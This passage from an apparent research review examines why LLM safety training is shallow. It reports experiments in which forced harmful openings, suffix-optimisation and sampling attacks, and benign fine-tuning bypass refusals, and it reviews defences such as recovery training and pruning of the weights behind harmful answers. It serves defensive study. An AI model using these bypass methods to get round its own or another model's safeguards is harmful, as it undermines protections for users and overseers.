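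A later training stage can also undo the effects of an earlier one. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, trained versions of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model that differed only in the last 500 million tokens of pretraining. All versions then received the same supervised tuning, which included example refusals, and the same DPO on 60,000 pairs that mainly reward helpfulness.

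The version that ended its pretraining on ordinary web text refused 89.5% of harmful requests after supervised tuning, averaged over three benchmarks. DPO then lowered that rate by 32 percentage points, compared with a drop of 38 points for a version without the extra 500 million tokens. These were plain requests, and the team counted refusals by looking for common refusal phrases near the start of each answer. A separate classifier agreed on 97–99% of answers, so the phrase count seems adequate here.

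Reinforcement learning on arithmetic also reduced refusals. When Lu and colleagues rewarded the web-text version only for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, its accuracy rose from near zero to 59%, and its refusal rate fell by 17 points.

The formula for the optimum doesn't predict this loss. The arithmetic reward doesn't favour any answer to a harmful request, so the odds of refusing should have stayed the same. But a real network uses the same weights for arithmetic and refusals, so an update that improves arithmetic can also change behaviour that the reward doesn't score, such as refusing.

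DPO can also have the opposite effect, as it did on the preference for harmless tasks in the OLMo 3.1 models that Nguyen tested.

### Training on recoveries

The most direct remedy is to put the missing contexts into the training data. Qi and colleagues built 256 examples, each from a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. During training, the refusal came straight after the request half of the time, and otherwise after the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer, often in the middle of a sentence. To preserve the model's other abilities, they also trained it on ordinary instructions with answers from the original model.

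Such text is incoherent and people would rarely write it, which may be why it works. A refusal in the middle of a harmful answer is very improbable, so its first words produce large gradients at positions where ordinary safety data provide little or no signal.

The harmful compliance rate of Llama-2-7B-Chat fell at every length tested:

| Length of forced opening | Before recovery training | After recovery training |
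|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |

This test didn't include the base model, which reached 68.6% without a forced opening. If forced openings didn't lower its rate below that, recovery training widened the gap at 40 tokens from at least 12 points to at least 64. The divergence from the base model also rose at later positions, as expected if the training affected more than the first words.

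In a test of general helpfulness, the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model fell only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. The benefit was smaller against attacks that don't supply the opening. Attacks that optimise a string of text at the end of the request succeeded for 18.4% of HEx-PHI requests, down from 36.5%. Attacks that use unusual sampling settings succeeded for 11.3%, down from 54.9%.

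All the forced openings in the table were within the range of lengths that the model had trained on. Lyu, Cai and colleagues provide a harder test. They gave Llama-2-7B-Chat either extra training on plain refusals or recovery training after exactly 50 harmful tokens, and then varied both the length and the position of the harmful text:

| Harmful tokens | At the start, plain refusals → recovery training | Later in the answer, plain refusals → recovery training |
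|---|---|---|
| 25 | 75.3% → 3.8% | 76.6% → 18.4% |
| 50 | 80.4% → 9.0% | 80.4% → 22.3% |
| 75 | 81.6% → 13.2% | 83.6% → 27.6% |
| 100 | 84.3% → 20.9% | 85.8% → 34.3% |

Most of the benefit carries over, but it shrinks as the test moves away from the training examples. The decline is steeper for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose rate after recovery training was 4.2% at 50 tokens and 29.0% at 100. Varying the length during training, as Qi and colleagues did, might help, but their published results stop at 40 tokens.

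Lyu, Cai and colleagues also trained the models to recover from harmful text later in an answer. For each example, they tried 32 positions and used the one where the model most strongly favoured continuing. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, this training lowered the rate for later harmful text to between 2.7% and 5.9%. It gave no extra protection at the start, where the rate was still 21.2% after 100 tokens. In Gemma-2-9B-IT, this training did worse at the start than ordinary recovery training at every length. Both results suggest that models learn to recover mainly at positions like those used in training.

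### Strengthening a preference that is already there

Bach and colleagues exaggerated the difference between the post-trained and base models with contrastive decoding, which needs no new training. At the optimum, that difference reflects the reward, so exaggerating it is roughly the same as increasing the reward advantage.

Suppose post-training has reduced the odds of continuing from 9:1 to 1:1, a factor of 9. Applying that factor three times instead of once gives odds of 1:81, so the model continues about 1% of the time. If post-training had left the odds at 9:1, the factor would be 1 and repeating it would change nothing. The fall from 47.5% to 0.2% after four-token openings therefore suggests that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct still had some preference for recovery, but one too weak to reliably stop it from continuing unless amplified.

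This method takes a lot of memory and compute, because the developer must load both models and run both for every token. It also lowered the score on ToxiGen, a benchmark about hateful statements, from 53.3 to 48.6, the largest change on any of the general benchmarks.

Bach and colleagues then tried to build the same effect into the weights. They trained each assistant to imitate an exaggerated version of its difference from the base model, and penalised high scores for the tokens that the base model favoured most. The harmful answers in training came from HEx-PHI, while the test requests came from AdvBench:

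| Post-trained model | Forced-opening compliance, before → after |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 23.0% → 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90.1% → 14.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 85.9% → 44.3% |
| Qwen-3-8B-Instruct | 96.1% → 16.4% |

Scores on five general benchmarks changed by at most 1.2 points. The transfer to a second set of requests is encouraging, but was much less complete in the newer models than in Llama-2. On Llama-2, the recovery examples of Qi and colleagues did almost as well, with a rate of 0.8%. A method tested only on Llama-2 could easily look more general than it is.

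Consistency training uses the model's own good behaviour as the target. Gautam and colleagues took the answer that an assistant gave to a plain harmful request and trained the assistant to give the same answer after a forced opening. This output-based version eliminated the added compliance. Three other versions, which trained the model's internal activations or attention patterns to match, failed because the plain and altered prompts share only the text before the forced opening, and the model already processes that text the same way.

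The training and test openings both came from ClearHarm requests and the same list of strategies, so the perfect score applies to openings similar to those used in training. Training on other problems is a better test of how far the benefit extends. For Gemma-3-27B, forced openings originally added 52 points to the compliance rate. They added 34 after consistency training against ordinary jailbreaks, which disguise the request itself. A version of the training that works on internal activations and targets flattery of the user also reduced the increase to 34.

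Training the model to stay calm under repeated rejection reduced the increase to 40, but the success rate of ordinary jailbreaks rose from 49% to 87%. The model had apparently learned to keep cooperating under pressure, so the smaller increase is not evidence that the model is safe. Gautam and colleagues report almost no change in general ability after any of these treatments.

### Corrections in pretraining

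Developers can also introduce corrections before post-training begins. Lu and colleagues ended the pretraining of one of their OLMo-2 versions with descriptions of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers, and critiques or revisions of those answers. This resembles recovery training in that a correction follows harmful text.

After supervised tuning, this version refused no more often than the web-text version. But it lost 24 points during DPO, compared with 32 for the web-text version, and 6 points during the arithmetic training, compared with 17. When DPO was repeated with a Pythia model, the two versions lost 11 and 25 points respectively. Imitating refusal phrases probably doesn't explain the difference, because another version was trained on text about rules and values that contained more explicit refusals, yet gained little protection.

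The timing of the safety text mattered. Lu and colleagues trained two further versions on the same safety text and filtered web text, but in opposite orders. During DPO, refusal on XSTest, a benchmark that includes unsafe requests, fell by 35 points in the version trained on the safety text last and by 51 points in the version trained on it first.

The effect may be too small to matter at the scale of current models. When the team added the same 500 million tokens after 4 trillion tokens of pretraining instead of 49 billion, the advantage fell from about 9 points to 0.5. The safety text also made the original OLMo-2 version refuse more harmless requests and lowered its average score on four general benchmarks by 0.9 points. Scores from a harmful-content classifier differed at most weakly between the two versions' outputs, so much of the benefit may be a general tendency to refuse. None of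 these tests used a poisoned prefix, and it is still unknown whether the safety text would help a model recover from one.

Refusals still depend on the chat format even when safety text is spread through pretraining. Minder and colleagues trained models this way, and the models stopped refusing when the prompt lacked the assistant's special token.

### When further tuning reverses the gap

A post-trained model can lose its advantage over the base model without any harmful training data. When Hawkins and colleagues lightly tuned Gemma-2B-IT on harmless instructions from Databricks, its rate of toxic completions on severe prompts rose from 1.5% to 14.6%. The base model's rate was 8.7%. Each model was tested on 1,000 prompts, so the differences from the base model before and after tuning are very unlikely to be due to chance.

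The extra tuning must have done more than erase the earlier safety training, because erasure alone should have left the rate near the base model's, not above it. The new examples may have taught the model to carry out every instruction directly, including an implied instruction to finish a hateful sentence. The optimum allows for a rate above the base model's, since tuning that makes continuation more likely can have this effect when nothing in the data favours recovery. But the experiment doesn't identify the cause, and one small model is not enough to show how common such a reversal is.

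There is stronger evidence that tuning on harmless data makes models refuse less. Bach and colleagues tuned Llama-2, Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5 assistants on the Databricks data, and the rate of harmful answers to plain requests rose from 0–1.4% to 21–26%. (They call this figure a rejection rate but treat lower values as better, so it must count harmful answers.) The size of the effect depends on the training data and the model. Qi and colleagues found that tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarise conversations raised its harmful compliance rate from 1.5% to 23.4%, while tuning it on school mathematics raised the rate only to 3.3%. The rate for Gemma-1.1-7B-IT stayed below 3% after both kinds of tuning.

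Qi and colleagues prevented most of this damage by limiting how much tuning could change the first five tokens of an answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate after the summarisation data was then 3.2%, and its summaries were almost as good as with ordinary tuning. The loss was larger in mathematics, where accuracy reached 37.4% instead of 41.7%. This safeguard follows from shallow alignment because it protects the tokens that largely determine whether the model refuses, but it gives no direct protection once someone else has supplied those tokens.

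Repairing a damaged model can still leave it vulnerable to a forced opening. After the Databricks tuning, Bach and colleagues applied their own training method to the three assistants and cut harmful answers to plain requests to 1% or less. But one repaired model still complied in 44.5% of cases when given a forced opening, compared with 47.4% before the damage.

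## What differs inside the two models when they read the same toxic text

Tuning on harmless data can make a model produce toxic output again, which suggests that post-training never removed the ability. But behaviour alone can't show whether post-training removes that ability, suppresses it, or makes the model better at recognising toxic input. Most of what researchers have found inside the network points to suppression. Post-trained models also carry more information about how toxic their input is, though it is unclear whether this makes them less toxic.

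### Reading a network and changing it

As a language model reads a text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. Later layers build on the hidden states of earlier ones, and the model computes its next-token probabilities from the last layer's hidden states.

A linear probe predicts a property of the text, such as its toxicity score, from a hidden state by multiplying each number in the state by a weight and adding up the results. If the probe predicts toxicity well on new texts, the hidden states contain information about toxicity, but the network may not use it. For example, a probe might predict a prompt's length just as well, even if length had no effect on how toxic the continuation was.

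Researchers have to change the network to find out what affects its output. Ablation switches off part of the network, pruning sets selected weights to zero, and activation patching gives selected neurons the activity that the same neurons have in another model. If toxic output then falls, the changed parts helped to produce it, at least on the prompts tested. But a part may do several jobs, so removing it can change the output for reasons unrelated to toxicity.

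### Probes for toxic input and output

Waldis and colleagues trained probes on the six model pairs whose completions they had scored. At each layer, they averaged the hidden states over all the tokens of the prompt or of the completion, and correlated the probe's predictions with the actual Perspective scores. These are the highest correlations for the base models:

| Hidden states of | Toxicity to predict | Highest correlation |
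|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Prompt | 0.83 |
| Completion | Prompt | 0.73 |
| Completion | Completion | 0.72 |
| Prompt | Worst of 25 completions | 0.67 |

Information about toxicity peaks in the first third of the layers and then declines. Post-training raised the correlations for the prompt's toxicity and lowered those for the completions' toxicity, mainly in the upper layers.

Some of the second change may arise because post-trained models write fewer toxic completions. Their completions' toxicity scores probably vary less, which by itself would lower the correlation. The increase for prompt toxicity is easier to interpret because the prompts are the same for every model.

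Waldis and colleagues then compared how different models completed toxic prompts. Models whose completions carried more information about the prompt's toxicity generally produced less toxic text, with a correlation of −0.89.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the models fall into two clusters. On toxic prompts, every base model is clearly more toxic than every post-trained one. Replacing the probe results with a label that is 1 for post-trained models and 0 for base models gives a correlation with toxicity of −0.94. Anything that post-training reliably changes, such as a habit of writing bullet points, could therefore produce a correlation close to −0.89. It would be better to test for the same relationship among the post-trained models alone, but six models are very few for that.

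The less toxic behaviour could also be the cause of the extra information rather than its result. The −0.89 comes from the hidden states of the completion, so if a model answers toxic prompts with refusals and mild ones with ordinary text, a probe can detect from the refusal that the prompt was toxic.

Two other results from the same study complicate the recognition account. Across kinds of toxicity, the relationship reverses, and models write more of the kinds that their hidden states encode more strongly, with a correlation of up to 0.81. A model can also become less toxic without getting better at recognizing toxicity. Versions of Llama-2 and Llama-3 trained with DPO against toxicity, and a similar version of Aya-23, wrote less toxic text, but probes found less information about toxicity in all their layers. These models had also lost information about the number of words in the prompt.

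To test for causation, Waldis and colleagues skipped one layer at a time from layers 2 to 10, where information about toxicity is strong. Expected maximum toxicity rose by 2.0 on average and by 6.2 when they skipped layer 7 (presumably in hundredths of the usual 0-to-1 score). For profanity alone, the largest rise was 16.0.

This test used only the OLMo base model, so it can't show that better recognition explains the gap between base and post-trained models. Skipping a layer also removes everything else that the layer does. The damaged model might write more erratically, which would raise the highest score among 25 completions even if the average stayed the same. A more specific test would remove only the direction that the probe reads, in both a base model and its post-trained version.

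### What DPO does to toxic neurons

Other researchers look for the parts of a network that produce toxic words. Each layer contains thousands of neurons. A neuron activates when the hidden state matches a certain pattern, and adds a vector to the hidden state that makes some next tokens more likely and others less likely.

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied GPT-2 medium, a base model with 355 million parameters. They trained a probe to tell toxic comments from harmless ones and looked for neurons whose vectors pointed in a similar direction to the probe's. Several promoted swearwords or insults. They then trained the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations of Wikipedia sentences. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke extremely toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

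Many tiny changes in earlier layers shifted the hidden states so that the toxic neurons became less active, while those neurons' own weights hardly changed. To show that the neurons still worked, Lee and colleagues multiplied the input weights of seven of them by ten. Toxicity rose to 0.458, slightly above its original level.

This is good evidence that DPO left the means of writing toxic text in place, but weaker evidence that DPO works by reducing these neurons' activity. Making a swearword neuron ten times as sensitive could raise toxicity even if that neuron contributed little to the original reduction. Amplifying the same seven neurons in the untuned GPT-2 would show how much toxicity the amplification adds by itself.

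The paper's main text gives no percentage for the toxic neurons' share of the effect. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, measured this share in GPT-2 medium and three larger base models. They trained each model with DPO on the same kind of data. They then set selected neurons in the untuned model to their average activity after DPO and measured how much of the reduction in toxicity this reproduced.

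| Model | Toxicity, before → after DPO | Share from 256 toxic neurons | Share from four large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 → 0.210 | 23.9% | 121% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 → 0.241 | 3.1% | 85% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 → 0.245 | 2.5% | 94% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 → 0.191 | 16.5% | 117% |

The 256 neurons are those whose vectors are most similar to the toxicity probe. Each model also has between 3 and 59 neurons that clearly promote toxic words, and these account for an even smaller share of the reduction, from 0.4% to 19.7%. GPT-2 medium has the highest share for both groups of neurons, so the original explanation fits the model it came from better than it fits the larger ones.

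The last column is calculated from the paper's toxicity scores. The four groups contain all the neurons that pushed the hidden state less towards toxicity after DPO. Some promote toxic words and became less active, while others oppose toxic words and became more active. The share can exceed 100% because patching leaves out the neurons that pushed the hidden state more towards toxicity after DPO.

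The groups together make up 52% to 58% of all neurons, and Yang and colleagues selected them because DPO had changed them in the helpful direction, so it isn't very surprising that copying only those changes reproduces most of the benefit. The result does show that the effect is spread across many neurons. The effects of separate groups also don't simply add together. In Mistral, patching about 71,000 active neurons that promote toxicity lowered the score by only 0.005, while patching the 256 most toxic ones lowered it by 0.052.

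Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO only thinly masks the harmful abilities learned in pretraining, and that small disruptions anywhere in the network could bring them back. The amplification experiment fits the first claim, but the patching experiments don't test the second. A change spread over half the neurons might be easy to disturb, or it might be robust because no single neuron matters much.

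Both papers post-trained base models only with DPO against toxicity. Ordinary assistants also go through supervised fine-tuning and learn to refuse requests, so they may suppress toxic text in other ways too.

### Pruning the weights behind harmful answers

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, come closer to comparing base models with assistants. They took several pairs of a base model and an assistant, removed weights that support harmful answers from both models in each pair, and tested the models by forcing the opening words of their answers.

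To choose the weights, they first collected harmful answers to 412 AdvBench requests, using a version of each assistant that no longer refused. (For a base model, they took the first ten tokens of each answer from the corresponding assistant and let the base model finish.) They then gave each weight w the score

w × (derivative of the loss on the harmful answers with respect to w),

where the loss is the negative log-probability of the answer. A strongly negative score means that setting the weight to zero should make the harmful answers less likely. The team took the weights with the most negative scores, spared any that mattered for ordinary instructions, and set the rest to zero. In the three main assistants this was about 0.0005% to 0.001% of all weights, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion. Pruning an equal number of random weights of similar size had almost no effect.

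The next table shows the results with forced openings on AdvBench requests. A classifier scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, based on both willingness to comply and useful detail. For each model, the pruned figures come from the setting that reduced harmfulness most without lowering accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, by more than 5 points.

| Model | Harmfulness, before → after pruning | Refusal rate, before → after pruning |
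|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B base | 0.66 → 0.35 | 19% → 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B post-trained | 0.58 → 0.05 | 35% → 59% |
| Qwen2.5-14B base | 0.59 → 0.04 | 48% → 79% |
| Qwen2.5-14B post-trained | 0.17 → 0.01 | 87% → 99% |
| Mistral-7B base | 0.55 → 0.45 | 23% → 13% |
| Mistral-7B post-trained | 0.70 → 0.24 | 40% → 83% |
| OLMo-3-7B base | 0.70 → 0.44 | 33% → 8% |
| OLMo-3-7B after SFT | 0.59 → 0.10 | 46% → 96% |
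| OLMo-3-7B after DPO | 0.28 → 0.01 | 79% → 99% |
| OLMo-3-7B after reinforcement learning | 0.45 → 0.00 | 87% → 99% |

Before pruning, the gap between base and post-trained models is small for Llama and reversed for Mistral, whose post-trained version had no explicit safety training. The gap is large for Qwen2.5, but Struppek and colleagues found gaps of at most 6 points for Qwen3. They allowed five attempts per request and used the most effective opening for each model, which probably explains part of the difference. In OLMo, DPO produced most of the gap, and reinforcement learning then removed some of it.

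The refusal rate counts answers that match a list of keywords, including answers that only warn the user. An answer can therefore count as a refusal and still be harmful, which may be why measured refusal and harmfulness both rose in OLMo's last stage.

Orgad and colleagues conclude that alignment training concentrates harmful output in a small set of weights that developers can remove without much other damage. They call this mechanistic compression. The Llama, Mistral and OLMo results fit the claim, since pruning worked much better on the post-trained models than on the base models. The Qwen base model is an exception, because pruning removed 93.5% of its harmfulness. The team points out that this model already refused often, so its pretraining data may have included safety examples.

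To check whether pruning only made refusals more common, the team also removed the weights behind refusal and measured how much harmfulness the original pruning still prevented. At the same limit on lost accuracy, pruning still reduced harmfulness by 82.3% in the Llama assistant and 95.2% in Qwen2.5-14B, but only 12.2% in Mistral. In OLMo, the reduction was 38.5% after SFT, 83.1% after DPO and 72.8% after reinforcement learning. For most of these assistants, pruning did more than encourage refusal, and in OLMo this additional effect became large only after DPO.

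That is reasonable evidence for the claim, but the base models did not go through this stricter test. The OLMo stages also differ in data and amount of training, not just in method. Orgad and colleagues say it would take a controlled experiment to separate the effects of alignment from those of additional training in general.

The pruned weights are necessary for most harmful answers under these conditions, but they aren't the whole mechanism, since a network with only those weights couldn't write anything. Training the pruned models on 30 harmful examples largely restored their harmful answers, although some of these had little useful content.

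### Removal, suppression or recognition

Removing only the refusal weights gives the most direct evidence on whether post-training removes the capacity for harmful output. These are the harmfulness scores with forced openings, without the other pruning:

| Model | Base | Post-trained | Post-trained, refusal weights removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.64 |
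| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.66 |
| OLMo-3-7B after DPO | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| OLMo-3-7B after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.62 |

Without their refusal weights, the Qwen assistants are slightly more harmful than their base models, and OLMo loses most of its advantage over its base model. The assistants must therefore have kept the ability to give harmful answers. Orgad and colleagues tuned the removal of refusals to make harmful answers as likely as possible, so the exact scores are probably on the high side, but this tuning could not have restored an ability that the network had lost.

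In Qwen2.5-14B, ordinary post-training doesn't behave like removal of the capacity for harmful answers. If the capacity were gone, a longer poisoned prefix should make little difference. That was the case for the pruned assistant, whose harmfulness rose only from 0.006 to 0.021 with up to 256 examples of harmful compliance in the context. The ordinary assistant's rose from 0.078 to 0.286. In Llama, even pruning didn't fully remove the capacity. The pruned assistant scored 0.004 after 4 examples and 0.245 after 16, slightly above the unpruned assistant's 0.218. Enough examples apparently let the network produce harmful answers without the missing weights.

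If DPO works by suppressing toxic text, the gap between the two models should narrow once the context favors toxic text strongly enough to outweigh the suppression. Suppose DPO lowers the log-odds of a toxic word by 3 in every context. If the base model gives the word a probability of 50%, the tuned model gives it 5%. If a longer toxic prefix raises the base model's probability to 99.8%, the tuned model's rises to 96%. The actual reduction may vary with context, and nobody has measured how the shift that Lee and colleagues found changes with prefix length.

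Suppression can also fail when something bypasses refusal. Orgad and colleagues removed refusals by pruning within five to seven consecutive layers, but no similarly narrow range worked for harmful answers. They compare refusal to a gate in front of abilities that remain intact. If refusal mostly operates at the start of an assistant's turn, a long forced opening would bypass it. This fits the experiment by Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, in which a new assistant marker brought refusals back.

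Assistants resist less well after long forced openings than after short ones. If their resistance came from better recognition of toxic text, they should resist at least as well, because a longer toxic prefix contains more evidence that the text is toxic. Either they recognise harmful text less reliably inside their own answers, or they recognise it and continue anyway.

The pruning study makes the second possibility plausible, because it found that recognising harm and producing it depend on largely different weights. After the team pruned the weights behind harmful answers, the Llama assistant still identified every harmful request when asked, though it also labelled 32% of harmless requests as harmful, up from 2%. Recognition and refusal are harder to separate. When the team pruned the weights behind refusal instead, Qwen2.5-14B went from identifying 99% of harmful requests to between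 18% and 63%, depending on the method.

Probes could distinguish the two possibilities. An experimenter would give both models in a pair the same harmful answers, cut at several lengths, and train a probe on each model's hidden state at the last token before the cut. An average over the whole prefix, as in the probes of Waldis and colleagues, would mostly reflect the earlier text. If the post-trained model's probe still detects harm after 500 tokens, when recoveries have almost stopped, recognition has not failed. If the probe's accuracy falls with the recovery rate, a loss of recognition could explain part of the narrowing gap.
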